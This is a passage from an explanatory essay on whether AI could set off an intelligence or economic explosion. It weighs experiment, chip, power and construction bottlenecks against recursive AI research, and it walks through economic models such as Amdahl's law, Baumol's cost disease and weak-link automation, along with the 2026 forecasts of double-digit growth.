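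Computer designers have a formula for this problem. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If *p* is the share of the time that speeds up and *s* is the factor by which it does, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes ten years, three of them spent thinking and seven on experiments and construction. Then *p*, the share of time spent thinking, is 0.3. Thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.37 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves seven years of other work, which makes the project only 1.43 times as fast.

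The formula treats the other seven years as fixed. Singularitarians reply that a better thinker would plan those years differently. The table extends the example with invented figures for the time saved.

| Change, added to those above | Thinking | Experiments and construction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 1 |
| Infinitely fast thought | 0 | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Half as many rounds of experiments and construction | 0 | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
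| Each round takes half as long | 0 | 1.75 years | 5.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the last two rows. To finish the project ten times as fast, the AI would have to cut the seven years of work outside a computer to one. To finish it a hundred times as fast, the AI would have to cut them to about five weeks. The dispute is therefore about how far intelligence can shorten that work.

### Fewer experiments, and more at once

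The fullest reply to Kelly, the essay *Think Twice* (2013), lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from each, run many at once, and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand.

Some history suggests that people are slow to use what they already know. According to *Think Twice*, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but nobody flew in one until 1783. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, gives a modern example. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports a researcher's view that even in AI, people could have invented the transformer, the network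 design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

These delays shrink from many centuries to 25 years and then to two years. Three selected cases prove little, but a field with many researchers probably has fewer overlooked ideas than a field with few. If so, a better thinker would gain least from existing knowledge in the fields where most people already work. Hindsight also makes a good idea look obvious, because people forget the equally plausible ideas that failed.

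Running experiments in parallel helps when they are independent. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemicals at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and hypothetical warehouses full of such machines. But drug companies have learned that mass screening is of little use when the test poorly predicts what will happen in patients.

Parallel work requires many more experiments when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose every experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome requires a different next step. A team that doesn't want to wait can run every branch at once. Replacing ten successive rounds this way takes 1,023 experiments, which a robotic laboratory might manage, but replacing 30 takes about a billion. An AI could reduce the number by predicting which branches matter, so combining good judgement with parallel laboratories would achieve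 more than either alone.

Making an experiment smaller can make it faster. A grain dropped a millimetre lands about 240 times sooner than a weight dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. But cells divide no faster in a tiny dish than in a large one, and a mouse still takes two or three years to grow old. Better instruments could partly help by detecting signs of ageing after a month, but researchers would still have to follow some mice for their whole lives to check that those signs predict lifespan.

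*Think Twice* accepts that researchers must first test a simulation against reality, but argues that they can then run it at machine speed, much as engineers now design bridges by calculation. Simulation can therefore replace later experiments far more easily than the early ones. Engineers have long known the physics that bridge design requires, but biologists do not yet know everything that a simulation of ageing would have to include.

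### Amodei's estimate for biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the 2025 work of the same title), Amodei tried to quantify how far faster thinking could make up for slow experiments and construction. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and directs laboratories over the internet. He then asked what would limit it, just as a shortage of planes limits an air force however many pilots it has.

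| What limits intelligence | Amodei's example | What an AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | learn from cells what now takes live animals |
| Lack of data | too few collider results to choose between theories | help to build a bigger collider sooner |
| Complexity | three bodies orbiting one another | predict slightly further ahead |
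| Human institutions | legal requirements for clinical trials | help to improve the trial system |
| Physical law | the speed of light | nothing |

The third limit is stricter than it looks because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only a fixed and often short time, about how long an error takes to double ten times.

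Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than once, and many of their projects started with little money. He concludes that talent is scarcer than equipment. Repeat discoveries could also occur because a first success brings a scientist better students and more freedom, making a second more likely.

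He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Although both mean an acceleration of about a hundredfold, these views are consistent if research has a fixed delay. Suppose an important project needs four successive rounds of experiments, each taking at least six months. No such project could finish in less than two years, but within ten years enough AIs could finish any number of them in parallel.

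Clinical trials are a hard case for this argument, but Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work. The arithmetic supports him, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of the benefit's size. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients, and a company can recruit them much sooner. The company still has to wait for the disease to take its course, though, and testing a drug against ageing would take decades unless researchers found a reliable early sign that it worked.

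Amodei and Kelly agree more than their tone suggests. Both reject instant transformation, expect real acceleration, and use the collider as an example. They disagree about the size of the gain, which Kelly never estimated. Amodei admits that his tenfold figure is a guess, and his company sells the AI that would have to achieve it. But he explains why the gain would be large and still limited better than anyone did in the earlier debate.

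### Naam's argument about AI itself

Kelly's objection seems weakest for AI that improves AI, because that work doesn't require experiments on mice. Ramez Naam raised a different objection in two 2014 posts on Charles Stross's blog. He argued that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, and might be four or eight times as hard.

A small model shows how much this matters. Let an AI of intelligence *A* do research at a rate *A*, and let the total research needed to reach that level be *A*^*m*. Then

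d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(2 − *m*) / *m*.

If *m* is 1, designing a mind twice as intelligent takes twice as much work, and intelligence grows exponentially. If *m* is 2, it takes four times as much work, and intelligence grows linearly. If *m* is 3, progress keeps slowing, even though each AI is better at research than the one that designed it.

Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that forecasting a singularity is like using the Drake equation to estimate the number of alien civilisations. The answer is a product of many probabilities, and nobody knows any of them precisely. That is fair, and Naam's exponent *m* also depends on which scale the forecaster chooses, because intelligence has no natural unit. Chess programs, in Ord's example, have improved linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

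Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, added that speed is a poor substitute for intelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) adapts a remark by Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh also noted that an AI might improve itself forever without ever passing a fixed limit, if each improvement is only half as large as the last. He still expected machines to exceed human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, so like Kelly he objected only to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

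Another of Walsh's arguments has held up poorly. He observed that learning programs got better at recognising speech but no better at improving learning programs. By 2026, AI companies were using their models for much of their own research, and Naam returned to the subject with data.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, which dies out if *k* is below one, *k* would then be roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and a hundred improvements by people would lead to only 11 to 25 more. Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

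Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 percent of the time took a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On coding tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a leading model reached the same success rate on tasks that take a person three hours. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, so the gap may partly reflect what OpenAI's staff chose to hand over. Anyone who forecasts automated research from test scores alone still needs to explain the gap.

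Two months later, Patel (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems that a machine can solve through persistence, as AI has recently done in mathematics. Companies want to know which training method works, and they rarely need a theory of why.

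He also reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. By a rough application of Amdahl's law, if AI alone made the work 1.5 times as fast, the part it sped up must previously have taken at least a third of the time. The law doesn't determine how much more of the work AI will eventually be able to speed up, so the result is consistent with progress either leveling off or surging.

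Naam and Patel could both be right about 2026. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research by August, up from under 1 percent in February, while Naam notes that the same data include no task that AI completed autonomously. Hanson's distinction between a single jump and lasting acceleration also applies here, and a year of data is not enough to tell which this is.

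Reading papers and writing code may not be enough for an AI to reach human ability in every field, either. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common view that general superintelligence will follow soon after companies automate AI research. He thinks an AI can learn to solve problems only if it has a supply of them, and that the hard ones come from slow and expensive work in the real world. This strengthens Kelly's objection, because the AI would have to wait for that work to become intelligent in the first place.

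### Robots that build robots

If machines did the physical work too, construction could speed up along with thought. Forethought treats this as an industrial explosion that might follow an intelligence explosion. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade, and in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025) Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe what such an AI might do with factories.

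| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | people who follow an AI's instructions | output rises tenfold within a few years |
| 2 | robots in fully automatic factories | robots and factories double about once a year |
| 3 | molecular machines | doubling in days or weeks |

The third stage depends on the disputed nanotechnology that Drexler proposed, but the second needs no new physics. For example, a $20,000 robot that worked 5,000 hours a year, at 40 percent of the pace of a person who earns $10 an hour, would do $20,000 worth of work and pay for itself in a year. This payback time is only a rough guide to how fast the robots could double in number, because the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply them would have to double too. The slowest of these to expand would limit the robots' growth.

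One industry has grown this fast before. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling production every year for four years. They did it by taking workers and materials from other industries, and total American industrial output did not quite double over the same period. Rapid growth in one product is therefore much easier than rapid growth across all industries, which Davidson and Hadshar's argument requires, although their robots would at least remove the shortage of workers.

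Today's robots are at an early point on this path. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said its robots were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work in its factories.

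Getting from 13,000 robots to a billion takes a little over 16 doublings, or about 16 years at one doubling a year. A robot industry could skip some doublings by converting car factories, and starting from a million robots would cut the time to ten years. The 2025 figures don't rule out such growth, but they show that the second stage had not begun, because people still built the robots and did most of the work in the factories that supplied them.

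### Chips, electricity and buildings

AI companies already depend on construction, since their models and experiments run on chips, and chip factories take years to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that new factories take two to three years, so the company's spending that year would add almost nothing to its output until 2028. His customers had told him that the supply of TSMC's chips was limiting them.

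Two months earlier, Satya Nadella of Microsoft had complained of the opposite problem, that he had chips he couldn't plug in because he didn't have enough buildings with power. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically waited nearly five years after applying to connect to the grid, compared with less than two years for those that opened in 2008. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the local utility warned in 2024 that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years for electricity.

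Companies have found ways around some of these delays. In 2024 Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, and ran many of them on gas turbines that arrived on trailers. Amodei has this kind of solution in mind, though people rather than AI thought of this one. It has limits, because turbine makers had sold most of their output for years ahead by the end of 2025. AI companies have also outbid phone and laptop makers for memory chips, but that works only until AI companies are buying most of the supply.

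The slow fields therefore do hold AI development back, because companies would use more chips and electricity if they could get them. But if METR's finding about Anthropic is representative, these fields had not reduced the pace of development by late 2026. Companies kept training larger models because they increased spending fast enough to buy a growing share of the world's chips and power. Once they are using most of the world's supply, they can grow only as fast as other people build factories and power stations.

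Better research might make up for a shortage of chips, but automated researchers use chips too. Patel reports that in the summer of 2026, the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. In "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. One version of their model implied that the substitution is quite easy, but another, which took into account that experiments grow along with the largest models, implied that it is hardly possible.

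Ord's account of feedback loops explains why both results could matter, one after the other. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds. Developing a better way to train the model takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The present machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which researchers first used to make images in the 1980s and manufacturers began using for mass production in 2019. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Growth could then speed up for a while as machines take over from people, and settle at a steady exponential rate once no important loop can get any shorter.

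## What happens to the economy when only some sectors speed up?

Amdahl's law describes how slow steps limit a single project. A whole economy is more flexible, because people can buy more of whatever gets cheaper and workers can change jobs. Kurzweil wrote little in his 2005 book about what this would mean for economic growth, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*. Economists have since worked out how growth in a fast sector spreads, or fails to spread, to the rest of the economy.

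### Quiggin's two futures

Quiggin raised this question in the same 2005 review in which he complained that shipping was as slow as in his great-grandfather's day. He thought another twenty years of Moore's law could have either of two very different results.

In Quiggin's first scenario, computers keep doing mostly the same jobs, but very fast and almost for free. Computing then shrinks as a share of the economy, and its contribution to growth disappears. The economy grows only as fast as its other industries, which Quiggin thought were barely growing. In the second scenario, digital methods take over one industry after another, as they had in photography and music, and each industry starts to improve as fast as computer chips. He gave the example of communications, where technical progress had run at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then jumped to 70 percent around 1990, at least for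 the kinds of communication that engineers could digitise.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose the price halves. If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 1.4 times as much computing but spend 29 percent less on it. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. Their spending stays the same only if the elasticity is one. Quiggin pointed out that growth could therefore continue at its familiar rate of around 3 percent only if the elasticity stayed very close to one. Economists call this a knife-edge condition and tend to distrust models that depend on one.

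He could think of one reason the elasticity might stay there. In problems such as weather forecasting, each step in accuracy takes many times more computation than the last, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only steady progress. Vinge had described the same possibility in 1998, calling it Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's law.

Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was a bit above one, because information technology had taken a growing share of investment. But the industries that depended mainly on information technology were still a small part of the economy. He was unconvinced that a singularity was near, but he did not rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

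### Baumol's cost disease

Quiggin's first future resembles what economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol studied why the performing arts kept getting more expensive. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did when it was written. The players' wages still rise along with other people's, because otherwise they would leave for industries where output per worker is growing. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

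Suppose output per hour grows 3 percent a year in factories and not at all in concert halls. After about 23 years, factory workers produce twice as much per hour, and if wages keep pace, a concert costs twice as many manufactured goods as before. People are richer, so they can still afford more of both. But if they want goods and concerts in roughly fixed proportions, a larger share of their money goes to concerts, and a larger share of workers have to be musicians.

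The economy's growth rate is an average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by what people spend on each, so growth slows as the fast sector's share of spending falls. If a fast sector grows 10 percent a year and a slow one 1 percent, the economy grows 5.5 percent while the two have equal shares. When the fast sector's share has fallen to a tenth, growth is only 1.9 percent.

Something like this happened to farming. American farms employed about 40 percent of the country's workers in 1900 and employ fewer than 2 percent now. Farmers became far more productive, but demand for food grew much less, so further progress in farming adds little to national output. In a 2008 study of American industries, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that during the second half of the twentieth century the shift towards slower sectors had reduced productivity growth by a little over half a percentage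 point a year, which is noticeable but far from enough to stop growth.

### A two-sector example

A small model contains both of Quiggin's futures. Let *A* be the output of a fast sector, *B* the output of a slow one and *Y* the output of the whole economy:

*Y* = (0.5*A*^*r* + 0.5*B*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

The number *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace one sector's products with the other's. If the relative price changes by 1 percent, the ratio of the quantities people buy changes by *s* percent. At *s* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as *s* approaches 1, *Y* approaches the square root of *A* × *B*.

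Both sectors start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. The slow sector stays at 1, while the fast sector grows to 1,000, which takes almost exactly ten doublings.

| Elasticity *s* | Total output *Y* | Fast sector's final share of spending | Growth in *Y* from the first doubling | Growth in *Y* from the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 percent | 33 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 32 | 50 percent | 41 percent | 41 percent |
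| 2 | 266 | 97 percent | 46 percent | 95 percent |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people need both products and can hardly replace one with the other. The slow sector then limits the whole economy, and total output, *Y*, can never exceed 2 even if the fast sector's output becomes infinite. This is Baumol's case and Quiggin's first future. With an elasticity of 1, the fast sector keeps half of all spending, so every doubling of its output raises *Y* by the same percentage. With an elasticity of 2, people switch to the fast sector's products, and the economy eventually grows almost as fast as that sector. If the slow sector then disappeared, *Y* would fall only from 266 to 250.

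The first doubling produces similar growth in all three cases, so an early observer could easily mistake one for another. The elasticity also differs between products. For example, software can replace Quiggin's parcel but not cement.

Holding *B* at 1 is a little too pessimistic, because workers would leave the fast sector as machines took over. In the first case, if they all moved to the slow sector and doubled its output, *Y* would reach 4 instead of 2. But that gain would come only once, since the fast sector would then have no workers left to move.

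### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus looked for early signs of runaway growth in American data. He considered two ways it might arise. Consumers might shift their spending towards information products as these got cheaper, as in Quiggin's second future. Or companies might replace workers with computers and other capital, meaning the equipment, software and buildings used in production. The number of workers grows slowly, but companies can keep adding capital, so if capital could easily replace workers, the main limit on growth would disappear.

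| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Did it appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the products that improve fastest | takes a growing share | no |
| Productivity | grows faster and faster | no |
| Wages | grow faster and faster | no |
| Price of capital goods | falls faster and faster | no |
| Capital compared with output | rises faster and faster | no |
| Capital's share of national income | rises | yes |
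| Computers and software as a share of all capital | rises | yes |

Nordhaus calculated that even the two trends that passed would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

One of the two passes, the rise in capital's share of income, is also doubtful. In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described research by another economist, Atkinson, which found that if statisticians apply the same accounting rules throughout, workers' share has not fallen, so capital's share has not risen. The productivity test was still failing a decade later. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI had so far contributed little to overall productivity growth. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, and they think the recent pickup in productivity began for other reasons, before generative AI had spread.

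These tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way. They are weaker evidence about the future because they show how well companies could substitute past computers for workers, and a machine that can do most of a person's job is a much closer substitute than a spreadsheet.

### Weak links and complete automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the two-sector idea to a long list of tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, people do each task until someone builds a machine that does it more cheaply, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Automation raises capital's share of income as machines take over more tasks, but it also lowers that share because people spend less on each automated task as it gets cheaper. The two effects can cancel out, so an economy can automate for centuries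 while growth and workers' share of income stay steady. This fits American history fairly well, since income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years despite electricity, cars and computers.

The same model allows a singularity if automation becomes complete. In a simplified version, let *K* be the number of machines, *A* the level of technology and *i* the share of output that people invest in new machines. If machines make everything and also do all the research, then

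d*K*/d*t* = *iAK* and d*A*/d*t* = *KA*^*φ*.

A negative *φ* means that new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing the first equation by the second gives d*K*/d*A* = *iA*^(1 − *φ*), so *K* eventually grows in proportion to *A*^(2 − *φ*). Substituting this into the second equation makes d*A*/d*t* proportional to *A*². Growth is therefore singular for every negative *φ*, meaning that *A* reaches infinity at a definite date.

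In this version, the singularity can still happen even if, as Naam objects, better minds get harder and harder to design, because the number of machines doing research grows fast enough to make up for it. But this result depends on the assumptions that no task needs a person and that land, ore and energy never run short. A single essential input that people can't expand is enough to stop the process.

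In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used the historical record to estimate how fast an economy might approach complete automation. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people had improved at theirs. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because machines improve at it faster than people would. Jones and Tonetti project that growth will speed up, but very gradually, with output only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

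Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* uses economists' work as an example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a large matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which numbers go in it.

The two-sector formula shows why the acceleration comes so late. If machines do a share *f* of all tasks so well that these tasks no longer limit output, and the remaining tasks stay as they were, output rises to (1 − *f*)^(1/*r*) times its original level.

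| Share of tasks automated | Output if *s* = 0.5 | Output if *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 1.005 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 1.19 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1.8 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 3.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. An economy could therefore automate most of its work without dramatic growth, then grow explosively as it automates the last tasks. *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the journal version of Jones's essay, puts long-run growth at perhaps more than 5 percent a year if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links. In some models it exceeds 10 percent.

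Jones also calculated what would happen if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he took to be half of the economy's inputs. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), total output would rise by only 19 percent, which matches an elasticity of 0.2 in the table. That figure assumes the replaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If they could all move into the remaining work and double the amount done, output would rise by 138 percent. Many accountants, for example, would be slow at construction work, at least at first, so the true gain would probably lie in between.

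*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* considers Jones and Tonetti's work a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will persuade the optimists, because little in the model is specific to AI and a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The optimists expect machines that can learn any remaining task, and the pace at which people automated weaving and bookkeeping is little guide to how fast that would happen.

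Some tasks may stay with people because customers prefer a person to do them. Imas told Patel that he expects human involvement to become the scarce good in services where people pay partly for it. A cafe's customers may want a human barista even if a machine makes identical coffee. Patel objected that baristas and dancers would spend part of their income on automated goods, while the machines would buy nothing from them, so the human part of the economy should keep shrinking. Imas did not claim to know whether this would happen. He recalled that in the early nineteenth century the economist David Ricardo came to expect mass unemployment from machinery. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but people used the money they saved to buy services, which created new jobs.

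### The dispute over double-digit growth

By 2026, people who built AI were publicly forecasting growth far beyond anything a rich country had experienced. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several examples. Amodei expected 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. The estimates in Cunningham's collection, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), range from 0.1 to 18 percentage points.

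Ben Moll is an economist at the London School of Economics, and Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago who also directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. They think the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun and will continue. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They write that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase the economist Milton Friedman used about monetary policy.

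Their baseline is itself a bold forecast. American output grew 2.4 percent in 2025. After 15 years, the economy would be 43 percent larger at that rate, nearly twice as large at 4.5 percent, and more than four times as large at 10 percent.

Other economists expect less growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted major progress in AI but growth rates similar to today's. Even when asked to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030, they predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, though they also expected about 10 million fewer jobs.

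*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece from Oxford in the Korea Times, makes the case with simple arithmetic. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 percent of the British and American economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20 percent. Care, construction and hospitality would hardly benefit. The formula suggests that even this sceptical figure is too high, because it values the extra legal work and banking as highly as the existing work. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises by only 11 percent. However, the piece may well underestimate how much work AI can take over, since office work extends far beyond those three industries.

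Moll has also bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet he made in August with the philosopher William MacAskill and others. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump can't win the bet. MacAskill and two partners put up $60,000, and Moll and one partner put up $240,000. At those stakes, MacAskill's side makes money on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. The stakes show only that the two sides disagree about whether the chance is above that figure. Money might also matter less to MacAskill's side if it wins, because people would be much richer by then.

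### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the most detailed case for growth at about ten times the present rate. They describe three ways AI that can replace people in most work would speed up the economy.

First, the number of workers would again depend on output. If an economy doubles both its workers and its machines, it can roughly double production with the technology it has. But more workers also find more ideas, so output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who then found more ideas, which may explain why Kremer found that growth rates rose with population. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI would restore the loop, because a company with more income can buy more AI workers.

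The second is how fast this workforce could grow. The number of people working in rich countries hardly rises each year, while companies can add AI workers as fast as they can build and power computers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that if AI workers are cheap, people would spend much of their extra income on more of them, and the effective workforce could grow by more than 10 percent a year. It adds that nobody knows how much computing power it would take to adequately replace a person or what robot bodies would cost, and that demand could raise chip prices.

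The third is a one-off gain from automating many tasks in a short time. The weak-link calculation can support either side, depending on the elasticity. Suppose the economy goes from 50 to 90 percent automated in ten years. By the earlier table, output rises fivefold if the elasticity is 0.5, or about 17 percent a year, which is above Amodei's forecast. If the elasticity is 0.2, output rises by half, or about 4 percent a year, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

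Nobody has measured this elasticity well. Published estimates of how easily one kind of work replaces another range from below one to above one, and economists can only study past technologies. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how consumers respond to falling prices and that filling the gap would need an effort like the Manhattan Project. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek review existing economic models and find that growth speeds up sharply in those where capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour.

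In the simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, which surprised the researchers. By the formula, automating 30 percent of tasks raises output by 43 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. That is 20 percent a year if spread over two years, but less than 2 percent a year over 20 years. Much of the simulation's high growth rate must therefore come from how fast it automates tasks, and the researchers themselves thought its default pace implausible.

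In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published by *Asterisk*, Besiroglu's opponent warned that the further a model is taken from the conditions it was designed to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Besiroglu replied that growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so a third acceleration would be consistent with history. He added that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Such episodes show that people can build roads, factories and power stations fast enough for double-digit growth. But those countries could buy machines and copy technology from abroad, while a country at the frontier has no more advanced economy to copy.

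Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. They gave it about even odds of happening this century. That estimate is compatible with Moll and Imas's claims, which cover only the next 10 to 15 years.

If robots also did the physical work, including building more robots, growth could be faster still. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year, based on American data on what each industry buys from the others. This is an upper limit because it assumes the economy concentrates on the industries it needs to reproduce itself.

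### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude, published the paper.

| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | 59 percent |
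| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 56 percent |
| Extreme | 32.4 percent higher | 45 percent |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. For this to happen, according to the paper, AI would have to outperform people at the vast majority of knowledge work, do nearly all of it without supervision, and create almost no new knowledge work for people. Companies would also have to adopt AI quickly, and AI would probably have to be improving itself.

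The model also has weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5, and they strongly affect wages. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, while everyone else, including electricians and builders, earns 34 percent more. This is Baumol's mechanism at high speed, since work that machines can't do becomes scarce relative to work they can. Almost none of the growth comes from faster science, because physical experiments still limit research in the model, and none comes from robots, which the researchers left out. They acknowledge that their model cannot produce a singularity.

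Growth of 15 percent is therefore surprising, and the speed of adoption explains much of it. The economy fits several years' worth of automation into the last two or three years before 2030. The scenario ends in 2030, so it does not show that growth could stay at 15 percent. Anthropic explains that the economy would double every 4.5 years at that rate (five, if growth compounds annually), but it has not yet doubled by the time the scenario ends.

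*AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes how Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark presented the result to finance officials in October. He told them that under certain conditions AI could raise American output to $44 trillion by 2030, almost 50 percent above the present level of just over $30 trillion. The model has output growing to about $33.5 trillion without AI, so the increase due to AI is the 32 percent shown in the table.

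Anthropic has an obvious interest in such figures, because a company whose products might transform the economy will get more attention from investors and governments. Jones was on the company's payroll from the end of June 2026, although his essay on weak links was already in proof when Anthropic approached him. The paper gives no probability for any scenario, and its modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Anthropic sent a draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, without asking them to endorse it, and published some of their criticisms. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Moll and Imas use the model to support their own view, since it produces double-digit growth only in the extreme scenario.

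### What GDP can miss

All these forecasts concern gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything a country produces. Philip Trammell, who heads economic research at Epoch AI, argues on his blog Philosopher count that GDP could grow slowly while life improves enormously, or the reverse.

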